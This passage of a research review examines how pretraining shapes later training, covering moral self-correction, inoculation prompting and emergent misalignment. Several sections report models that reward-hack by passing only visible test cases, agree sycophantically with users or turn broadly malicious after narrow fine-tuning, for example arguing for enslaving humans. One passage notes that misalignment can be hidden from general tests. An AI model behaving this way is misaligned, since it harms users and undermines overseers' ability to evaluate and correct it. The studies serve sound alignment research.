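Scheurer and colleagues concluded that only the largest models could use feedback accurately. However, scoring by exact match can make steady improvement look like a threshold. If a model handles each word of a 20-word sentence correctly 80% of the time, it gets the whole sentence right about 1% of the time. At 95% per word, that rises to about 36%. The smaller models may therefore have understood more of the request than their scores reflect. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 at the two larger sizes, so the ability doesn't seem to have come from OpenAI's instruction training.

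They then tried written feedback on a more realistic task, summarizing Reddit posts. They commented on 100 summaries and had the largest InstructGPT model write 20 revisions of each. For each summary, they used an automatic measure to pick the revision most similar to the comment, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions. Evaluators preferred this model's summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test used only 100 posts, and the standard error of each figure was about five points, so this is weak evidence that the comments improved the trained model.

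In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned five pretrained models to summarize one aspect of a passage, critique their own summary and revise it. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique objected that the setting was a video game, and the revision added that the game was Minecraft. The larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious faults. Revision clearly improved the larger models' summaries but had little or no effect on the smaller models' summaries. However, the five models differed in pretraining data as well as size.

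The cleanest comparison across model sizes comes from Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They applied RLHF, with the same human feedback data, to eight models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters, then tested how the models responded when a prompt asked for an unbiased answer.

One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a cab and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text didn't contain the answer, so the correct choice was "can't be determined". Asking the largest model not to rely on stereotypes cut its bias score by about 43%, and having it first write out how to avoid them cut the score by 84%.

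Ganguli and colleagues found that the ability to avoid stereotypes on request appeared at 22 billion parameters. On the stereotype questions, though, the smaller models had bias scores near zero even without the request, so there was almost nothing to correct. A second test, in which models filled in pronouns in sentences about people's jobs, gives better support for the threshold. Without the request, models of every size used female pronouns at rates that correlated at about 0.6 with the real share of women in each job. The request reduced this correlation only in models with at least 22 billion parameters.

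One objection is that size studies mix up language understanding with general ability. Larger models are also better at copying text exactly, answering questions and writing summaries, and any of these could explain the results. The pronoun test partly answers this objection because it included requests that pulled in opposite directions. When the largest model was asked to avoid stereotypes and reason in writing, its correlation fell to about 0. When the prompt instead gave the percentage of female pronouns to use for each job, the correlation rose to nearly 1. General ability alone would not move the correlation in both directions, so the model must have been using the content of the request. But the test doesn't show whether the smaller models lacked the concept of a stereotype or had it and couldn't act on a request about it.

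### How far the thresholds have moved

Much smaller models can now do some of this. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) repeated two of the bias tests on seven models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. All the models with at least 3.8 billion parameters became less biased when asked to. A 1-billion-parameter model became worse, and the two smallest couldn't answer in the required format.

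The 3.8-billion-parameter model, Microsoft's Phi-3, beat every Llama 2 model on one of the benchmarks, including the one with 70 billion parameters, so size wasn't the deciding factor there. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety training, but they did not compare Phi-3 with a version that lacked this training.

When asked to give biased answers, the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models did worse on every task than they had with no request about bias. These models were following instructions about bias in either direction, which is useful to a developer but isn't evidence that they prefer fairness.

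In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) ran most of the constitutional AI procedure on Llama 3-8B, an open model with less than a sixth as many parameters as the one Bai and colleagues used. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, and the model's score on a general helpfulness test fell by about 10%. The final model also tended to repeat closing pleasantries over and over. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the revised answers and concluded that small models struggle to improve themselves. A larger model trained on equally messy revisions might have done the same, but Zhang tested only one size.

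Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested self-critique on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after abliteration had removed their tendency to refuse. Self-critique greatly reduced harmful answers from the two Llama-based models but helped the Gemma and Qwen models less. *Reflect* (2026), a method in which a model checks and revises its answers against written principles, remained effective on GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest model in its family. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) trained small models to correct their answers using data the models had generated, though it covered only question answering and ran each experiment once.

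Better pretraining data and distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's outputs, could each explain why smaller models now succeed. The two are hard to separate. Phi-3 involved some of both, because its pretraining data included text written by other language models. Zhang's Llama model was trained to follow instructions using GPT-4's answers, and GPT-4o supplied the preference labels in the second stage. Llama itself generated only the critiques and revisions.

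In the four-model comparison, self-critique worked well on both Llama-based models. One had learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, while the other was ordinary Llama 3.1-8B, so distilled reasoning can't have been essential. But the Llama-based models differ from Gemma and Qwen in too many ways for the comparison to show what did matter. A proper test would be to pretrain small models of one size on different text, then post-train each one with and without answers from a larger model.

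### Critique that does not improve the work

A model might also write fluent criticism that has little to do with why its next answer is better. Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revised answers were generally less harmful. When they skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, large models did about as well, and only the smaller models had noticeably benefited from critiques.

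Saunders and colleagues tested this more carefully by comparing revisions written with and without a critique. The critique helped only when the model wrote several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful. Using similar computation to write several direct revisions and keep the best one may have worked even better. They also found that models could often identify a flawed answer without being able to point out the flaw, with no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

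Feedback from people can contain information that the model doesn't have. When Scheurer and colleagues supplied a human comment and selected the best of 20 revisions, the result addressed at least one of the comment's points 72% of the time. Without the comment, revisions addressed one of those points 15% of the time. In a 2023 follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, revision without feedback did better than it had the year before, so a comment may add less as models improve.

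Self-critique can't add outside information, but it can change how the model uses what it already knows. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) supports this. Asking for a less harmful answer shifted the model's internal activations, and adding that shift directly to the activations changed behaviour more than asking did. However, *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concluded that models aren't sensitive to moral differences and make poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves.

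In constitutional AI, poor critiques may not matter much, because the model trains only on the revisions. Critique quality matters more when people rely on critiques to judge an answer, but imperfect critiques helped there too. Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labelers found that flaw 45% of the time when shown the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

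### Changing one sentence in the training prompts

Inoculation prompting is a more direct test of how the meaning of words affects training than comparing models of different sizes, because researchers train copies of one model on the same answers and change only a sentence in the prompt.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish, all-capitals answers to mathematics problems, and the model learned both habits. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" added to every prompt, and removed the sentence for testing. This model answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the added sentence was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish in ordinary lower-case text.

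Tan and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes the unwanted habit less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This fits the $1-p$ rule for supervised training, under which a token that is already likely gets only a small update. If the added sentence raises a Spanish word's probability from 0.01 to 0.95, the push on its score falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The capital letters are still unlikely, so the model still learns those.

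The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the training answers contained insecure code, adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the wider misbehaviour. A longer prompt that described subtle errors in the code also worked. A control prompt with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found similar results with smaller open models. In one test, they trained a model on programs that cheated by passing only the visible test case. Adding a request for such programs to the training prompts made the model cheat less afterwards, while adding unrelated instructions worked much worse. Across four settings, prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training were generally better at preventing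 the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

The explanation based on surprise doesn't fit every case, because the method also worked on Qwen 2 7B, a base model that never cheated in response to these requests before training. The requests may have made cheating slightly more likely, but not enough to appear in the samples, or the model may have learned to follow them early in training. Either way, the meaning of the requests seems to have mattered, because the unrelated instructions would have been just as easy to associate with cheating.

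### Giving a meaningless prompt a meaning

These results compare different sentences, but a stricter test keeps the sentence the same and changes what the model has learned to associate with it. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well against Spanish as the explicit sentence. "You are Alice" had only a weak effect against capitals, so a newly learned association isn't always enough.

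O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this on a much larger scale. They invented a word for a special context in which an AI may behave badly, and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. In one document, an AI tells someone with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and watch the symptoms. A note explains that outside that context, the AI would have recommended emergency care.

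After ordinary chat training, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with system prompts placing it in the special context. In tests without these prompts, it gave risky advice 21% of the time. A model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without midtraining did so 49% of the time. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

This is good evidence that what a model learned before fine-tuning can determine what it learns from the same prompts and answers. The midtraining documents also described AI systems behaving well outside the special context, and those descriptions alone could have helped. They seem less likely to be the main cause, because Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment. The result did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion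 parameters, and ordinary inoculation prompts, which use words the model already understands, worked better overall.

### Effects that do not depend on meaning

A fixed sentence can also work as a simple cue. A model may learn to behave in a certain way only when the sentence is present, whatever the sentence means. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this by replicating seven inoculation experiments with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus.

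In some experiments, irrelevant prompts suppressed the trained behaviour partly or completely. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, they instead made both habits more likely to appear in other kinds of conversation. The relevant prompts in that experiment suppressed the wanted habit as well as the unwanted one. Both habits often returned when the prompts used thousands of different wordings, so that no single sentence could serve as a cue. Riché and Warncke conclude that cues explain part of the effect, but that how much they explain depends heavily on the experiment. They ran each condition only once, on fairly weak models.

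A network trained from scratch could learn to respond to any repeated cue, but it could not use a prompt's meaning to keep one habit and drop another. Selective effects are therefore better evidence that a model understands instructions than a response to a cue is. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found selective effects in a comparison of three models with 6.9 billion parameters, two with pretraining designed to improve alignment and one with ordinary pretraining. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in all three, and prompts that described the bad behaviour worked better than placebo prompts. Ordinary pretraining apparently taught the model enough about the words for the method to work.

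Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour from the model. Tan and colleagues could bring it back with some later prompts, even "You write secure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the behaviour was more likely to return when a prompt put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording did. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the view that the model's representation of a prompt matters more than the exact words.

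Suppressing a bad behavior also doesn't teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculating a model against agreeing with users' false claims rarely led it to correct them. A developer could use the method to keep training on overconfident medical answers from making a model overconfident in general, but would still need examples of answers that state the evidence accurately.

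### Ethics prompts in text games

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) describes MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of games that Pan and colleagues built from text-based stories. The benchmark covers both agents trained by reinforcement learning and agents that run on language models. At each step, the agent chooses from a list of possible actions, some of them unethical. It earns rewards for reaching goals in the story.

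Agents trained by reinforcement learning without ethical safeguards were the best at reaching their goals and also behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving ethically. But a developer can give a language-model agent an ethics prompt, a written request to avoid harming others while playing. An agent that has learned only from game rewards cannot follow such a request, so a developer would have to change its reward or block harmful actions with a separate classifier.

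This shows a practical advantage of understanding instructions, but it doesn't show that pretraining made the language models more ethical. The reinforcement learning agents had trained to maximize the game's reward and GPT-4 had not, so the training objective could explain much of the difference in behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao's experiments support this explanation, since reinforcement learning on a flawed reward led even pretrained language models away from what the designer wanted. A fairer comparison would also train a pretrained model on the game rewards, then test whether it still followed the ethics prompt.

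## Toy models with a pretraining stage of their own

Researchers can deliberately give a small network a prior. Geodesic set the starting mixture of its softmax model by hand, and Jelley and colleagues pretrained a game agent on recordings of human play. Researchers can also pretrain a small network on artificial text and then apply the kind of training that developers use on large models. If an effect known from large models also appears in this network, the effect needs a structured prior but not human writing.

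Emergent misalignment is a good test case, because the leading explanation for it refers directly to characters in human writing.

### From insecure code to general malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure Python code. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including arguments for enslaving humans.

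*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect.

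A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect isn't just a loss of learned refusals. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that the training draws on something already represented in the model.

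### Characters learned in pretraining

To find out what that might be, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and people can often interpret it by looking at the text that activates it. This dictionary had 2.1 million features and came from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining data.

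They compared the features' activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept 1,000 candidates that had become more active. They then steered the model with each one, which means replacing an activation $h$ with

$$h'=h+\alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

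According to this account, a model learns in pretraining to predict many kinds of speaker, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a villain feature, because that makes the advice more likely and so lowers the loss. The same feature also affects what the model writes about money and politics, so it misbehaves on those topics too.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Steering Gemma 3 27B with one feature, which responds to attempts to make an assistant "evil" or uncensored, produced them 62% of the time. Steering with any feature might damage a model, so in three of the models they also tried features picked at random from those whose activity had changed in fine-tuning. The highest misalignment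 rates these features produced without making the model incoherent averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen for their meaning.

The features that caused misalignment responded to recurring stories about villains and domination in a million web documents, which served as a stand-in for the models' unpublished pretraining data. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. One explanation is that questions with bad answers train a model to speak as the villain, while stories teach it what a villain would say.

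Steering shows that a feature can control behaviour, but not that the feature's human meaning causes misalignment to spread. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a more direct test by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their model learned to cheat for reward and became misaligned more broadly. When they used pretraining-style documents to break the conceptual link between cheating and bad behaviour, the broader misalignment disappeared. Inoculation prompting works in a similar way, by changing what the bad answers imply about the model.

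Stories about AI don't seem necessary for the effect. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on each of three sets of bad advice, and all four became misaligned, including the one whose pretraining text contained little discussion of AI. The character account is consistent with this result, because removing text about AI leaves most of the text about human villains.

The pretrained model's behavior also only partly predicts where misalignment will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored models on each question before any post-training and again after narrow fine-tuning. The average correlation between the two was about 0.3 on their larger question sets, so the earlier scores account for roughly 9% of the variation in the later ones. Internal activations from before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation.

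Wang and colleagues reversed the misalignment with about 120 examples of secure code. That is easier to explain if fine-tuning had strengthened an existing feature than if it had built new harmful behaviours. But a model can pass general tests and still be partly misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless fine-tuning hid the misalignment from such tests, but prompts resembling the bad training data still brought it out.

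### Reward models that come to prefer harm

A reward model outputs a score and does not speak as a persona. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested whether the effects of narrow training also spread beyond the training topic in reward models. They fine-tuned open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or personal finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. One pair responds to a parent describing a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer is to see a doctor that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

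A different language model generated the test pairs, so that the reward model could not succeed by recognizing one writer's style. A control reward model was trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as better. The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Politeness control | Harmful medical pairs | Harmful financial pairs |
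|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in eight domains | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Open-ended questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The reversal was nearly complete for advice but much weaker for open-ended questions. On the safety part of a standard benchmark, the reward models lost 7 to 11 points of accuracy but did not reverse their preferences. Puri and Prakash therefore think the models learned a narrow preference, perhaps for plausible bad advice, rather than a general preference for harm. They did not test whether a policy trained on these rewards would become misaligned.

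Part of the change was unrelated to harm. Before fine-tuning, sound advice scored 37 points higher than harmful advice on average. The politeness training shrank this gap to 3 points, so narrow training of any kind seems to bring the scores closer together. Only training on the harmful pairs made harmful advice score higher than sound advice. After 10 of 63 training steps, the gap had already shrunk a great deal, but sound advice still scored higher.

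The character account must be broader to explain these results. A feature that marks advice as reckless, whoever gives it, could spread in a reward model, but a villain's voice can't. Puri and Prakash did not look for such a feature. Their reward models started from language models with ordinary pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect requires pretraining on human text.

### A copy built from invented language

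In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) first arranged bad natural-language answers in a grid of three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). Models fine-tuned on one cell of the grid misbehaved more on tests that shared its task than on tests that shared its domain. They then rebuilt the grid without any human text, using an artificial language in which they could control how similar the domains and tasks were.

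The basic unit of this language is a step, which represents an idea. Each step has a small grammar that can express it as several different strings of tokens, much as people can phrase an idea in different ways. A domain is a set of 16 steps, with probabilities for moving from one step to another. To write a prompt, a program takes a random walk of three to six steps through the domain and puts a task label in front.

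A task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk, and every rule has two variants. In one task, for example, the answer is the last step under variant 1 and the first step under variant 2. If the walk goes through steps 4, 25 and 46, the answer is 46 under variant 1 and 4 under variant 2. The network is given only tokens, so it has to learn the steps, domains and rules from them.

A GPT-2-small network with random weights went through three stages of training. It pretrained for 15,000 updates on a mixture of both variants in every cell. It then had 3,000 updates of "alignment" on variant 1 in every cell. Finally, it had ten updates of "misalignment", with 16 examples each, on variant 2 in a single cell. For each cell, the measure of spread is

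$$\Delta v_2=v_2^{\text{after}}-v_2^{\text{before}},$$

where $v_2$ is the percentage of answers that match variant 2 before or after the final stage. If a cell goes from 5% to 45%, for example, the spread is 40 points. Answers that match neither variant count as incoherent.

One experiment used a grid of five domains and six tasks. The final stage used a task about which steps in the walk occur once and which repeat.

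| Task in the test | Increase in variant 2 across the five domains |
|---|---|
| Unique or repeated step (the trained task) | 84 to 93 points |
| Most or least frequent step | 59 to 78 points |
| Last or first step | 28 to 39 points |
| Two tasks with longer answers | 11 to 21 points |
| Majority or minority step | About 0 |

The trained task changed almost completely in every domain, including one that shared almost nothing with the training domain. Incoherent answers stayed rare. The change spread unevenly to other tasks. Askin and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the tasks' rules, since the most affected tasks select a step by its position or by counting. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is incomplete, because the majority task also requires counting and didn't change at all.

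A larger grid tested similarity more carefully. In four of its tasks, the network had to give the first step belonging to one of two sets, and the researchers chose in advance how much the sets overlapped between tasks. For example, two tasks whose sets of 32 steps had 28 in common shared 28 of 36 distinct steps, a similarity of 0.78. Variant 2 spread less as either the tasks or the domains became less similar, and differences between tasks had a larger effect than differences between domains. In a separate run, the trained task also changed by 21 to 37 points in two domains that the network had never seen at any stage.

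Variant 2 spread further across domains for tasks that the aligned network performed more accurately. Askin and colleagues suggest that a network uses the same computation in every domain for a task it has learned well, so changing the computation in one domain changes it in all of them. For a poorly learned task, it may use a separate computation in each domain. The trend is based on only six tasks. It is partly due to the harder tasks also being harder to change in the training cell, but a weaker trend remained after the researchers accounted for this.

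**The share of variant 2 in pretraining.** The researchers pretrained four networks on data containing 32.5% to 100% variant 2, then gave them the same alignment and misalignment training. For the easiest task, the share made little difference, and variant 2 appeared in 15% to 18% of answers in the untrained cells. For the hardest task, its rate in those cells rose from about 7% to 15% as the pretraining share increased, and from 20% to 37% of the trained cell's rate.

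These figures suggest that a prior affects how far later training spreads, but they are the final rates of variant 2, without the aligned network's rate subtracted. A network that saw more variant 2 in pretraining may have kept more of it through alignment, in which case some of the rise was there before the final stage. There was also only one network for each share.

The copy also reproduces the steering result. Askin and colleagues computed the main direction in which the activations of the aligned and misaligned networks differed. Adding a multiple of this direction to the aligned network cut variant 1 from 96% to 23% of answers. Subtracting it from the misaligned network helped only slightly, raising variant 1 from 55% to 64%. Since this network was trained on data with no characters, control by a single direction is not evidence of a character. The evidence for characters in GPT-4o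 comes from the text that activates its features.

The labels "aligned" and "misaligned" record only which variant the researchers trained in which stage. Neither variant is good or bad in itself, and swapping the labels would leave the mathematics unchanged. The copy shows that ten updates in one cell can change behaviour in many others, that the change follows shared computation, and that one direction can partly control it. Any structured prior might be enough to produce these effects.

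The copy can't reproduce the jump from insecure code to enslaving humans. The two share no rule like picking the first step of a walk. People connect them because both are harmful, and a model can learn that connection from human writing. The artificial pretraining data also has nothing like a character, because the program chose the variant separately for each example. To imitate a character, the data would need hidden writers who consistently used variant 2 across many tasks.

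### Inferring who is writing

An older toy model has hidden writers of roughly this kind, although it was built to explain in-context learning. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", GPT-3 predicts "Polish".

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model infers what kind of document it has been given. They generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, each from one of five sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, which moves between hidden states at random and emits a token from each one. Because each document had a single source, predicting its later tokens well required inferring the source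 from the earlier ones.

If a prompt contains examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the probability that they came from source $s$ is approximately

$$P(s\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\propto P(s)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid s).$$

Suppose the five sources are equally likely at first and each example is twice as likely under the true source as under any other. One example raises the true source's probability from 0.20 to 0.33, five raise it to 0.89, and ten to more than 0.99. The network has already learned all five sources, so the prompt only identifies which one produced the examples.

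Small networks pretrained on this data learned in context, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Larger networks did better. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers predicted ordinary text equally well, but their in-context accuracy was 81% and 85%, respectively.

The failures are more informative about the prior. When all the pretraining documents came from one source, extra examples in the prompt didn't help. Pretraining on random transitions failed too, even though that data included every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. The networks also failed on prompts from five new sources. *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which includes later experiments on the same dataset, also found that in-context learning failed when the prompt didn't match the pretraining topics.

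In-context learning therefore needs pretraining data from several sources that each stay consistent throughout a document, but the content doesn't have to be human. Human writing matters because of the sources it contains, such as biographies, medical leaflets and villains' speeches. Because a language model knows these sources, it can treat three names and nationalities as the start of a pattern.

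The character account of emergent misalignment has the same form, with bad answers as evidence about who is speaking. Unlike fine-tuning, a prompt doesn't change the weights, but Vetter and colleagues cite a study by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow bad examples in a prompt were enough to cause emergent misalignment. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reused the artificial documents and found that, with an extra term in the training loss, a network can store the task it has inferred in a single internal vector, which may be related to steering. Nobody seems to have combined the two toy models by pretraining a network on text from consistent hidden writers and then fine-tuning it on one writer's answers to a single task.

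### Traits that pass through shared weights

The prior in the next toy model contains no knowledge. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from outputs that have no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer them too.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in small classifiers of handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the ten digits and a few auxiliary outputs that its training ignores. After the teacher has learned to recognize digits, a student with the same initial weights trains to match only the auxiliary outputs. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a version with three auxiliary outputs, in which the student sees 60,000 images of random noise. The student never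 sees a digit or a label. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues' student still classified more than half of the test digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran controls on a similar network:

| Condition | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
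| Different initial weights | 9.5% |
| Same initial weights, training only the layers shared by both kinds of output | 73.1% |
| Same initial weights, training only the auxiliary outputs' own weights | 8.4% |

Their explanation is easiest to see for small changes. Let $\Delta$ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the auxiliary outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's auxiliary outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, we multiply it by the teacher's own change:

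$$\Delta\cdot\eta J^{\top}J\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so to a first approximation the student can't move away from the teacher. If the teacher took one small step to reduce its error on digits, the student's step reduces its own error on them too. The argument fails when the networks start from different weights, because the gap between them is then mostly unrelated to what the teacher learned. It also weakens when the teacher moves far from its starting weights. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student's accuracy first rose as the teacher trained, then fell once the teacher was far from the shared starting point.

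The shared starting point here is random weights, so subliminal learning doesn't require pretraining or human content. Pretraining determines which traits a language model can pass on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences from a teacher with a bias towards cats, and the model went from naming the cat as its favourite animal in 3% of answers to 91%. A network that had never learned about cats could copy a change in weights, but that change would not give it a preference for cats.

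The digit classifier may also work differently from a language model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect in language models to a constant shift in their activations. Allowing only such shifts in the digit classifier left its accuracy near 10%. Askin and colleagues also mention a report of transfer between different base models, which the argument from shared weights doesn't predict.

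A student model can acquire misalignment the same way. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments, a student learned to match a misaligned teacher's token probabilities on correct solutions to math problems. The student then gave misaligned answers to 22% of test questions about medicine and sports, while the original model did so for 7%.

The bad answers that cause emergent misalignment might carry a hidden signal as well as their visible content, since language models wrote most of them. GPT-4o even wrote the bad advice that Wang and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-4o. But a hidden signal can't be the main cause of emergent misalignment in general. Vetter and colleagues used answers from Claude to misalign Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which don't share its weights. Zhang and colleagues also caused broad misalignment with chemistry answers that people had posted online.

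Training on the most downvoted chemistry answers did more damage than training on the most upvoted ones, but both did some. Part of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may therefore be a loss of earlier safety training, which can happen without villainous characters or a hidden signal. This loss can't explain all of the misalignment, because the version of GPT-4o that never had safety training also became misaligned.

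## Which toy setups can contain each mechanism

Askin and colleagues' artificial language had nothing that represented malice, so it could reproduce only part of emergent misalignment. Every toy setup has gaps like this, and researchers can often identify them before running an experiment.

In the table, "absent" means that the setup cannot contain the mechanism, however large the setup is. "Added" means that the mechanism is present only if the designer builds it in. "Weak" means that the mechanism arises without special design, but in a narrower or less reliable form than in a large language model.

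| Setup | Available features | Knowledge of human norms | Understanding of instructions | Starting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax bandits and gridworlds with a separate score for each option | Absent: the scores share no features | Added: a preset lean towards one motive | Absent: no language | Added: preset probabilities |
| Linear and random-feature models | Added: chosen inputs or a chosen starting direction | Added: a start that favours one rule | Absent: the inputs are lists of numbers | Absent: the model labels inputs and takes no actions |
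| Deep reinforcement learning from random weights | Absent, unless the inputs already supply them | Absent: no earlier data | Added: a few commands taught during training | Weak: random actions sometimes succeed |
| Agents pretrained by imitation | Weak: features of one game | Weak: players' habits in that game | Added: recordings need accompanying text | Weak: competent, but only in that game |
| Small transformers pretrained on synthetic languages | Added: the rules of the language | Added: a lean towards one rule | Added: labels with fixed meanings | Added: the mixture of answers in the data |
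| Small models pretrained on real text | Weak: common words and simple facts | Weak: simple manners and morals | Weak: requests like those in the data | Weak: fluent but narrow, or broad but unreliable |

A gridworld is only a task, so its row depends on the model that learns it. A network trained from scratch on a gridworld belongs in the third row. A large language model playing the same gridworld has all four mechanisms, though the task may not activate any of them.

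The "added" entries for human norms cover only half of that mechanism. Geodesic, like Yao and colleagues, built the prior into the model, so neither result can show which interpretation human writing favours, or how strongly. A designer can give a small network a bias towards honesty over length and measure how many contrary labels overturn it, but testing whether human writing produces that bias requires a model trained on human text.

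### Limits of size and limits of data

Making a setup larger doesn't change an "absent" or "added" entry. A bandit with a million options still doesn't process text, and a larger Atari agent that starts from random weights still has no prior information about human norms. The "weak" entries may improve with size, but only as far as the data allows.

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) is a good example of both limits. To find out how small a language model can be and still write coherent English, Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a child of three or four would understand. Each request included three random words from a list of about 1,500 and features such as a dialogue, a bad ending or a moral. Models with 1 to 35 million parameters could train on these stories in at most 30 hours on a single GPU.

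A second version of the dataset put instructions before each story, such as words to include, a sentence to use or a summary to follow. GPT-4 graded the models' new stories out of ten for how well they followed the instructions. Among models of the same width, those with one, two and four layers scored 5.8, 8.0 and 8.4. A twelve-layer model scored 8.2, and GPT-4's own stories scored 9.3. A one-layer model is therefore too small for this task. Scores did not improve beyond four layers, which suggests that something other than size, perhaps the data, then becomes the limit.

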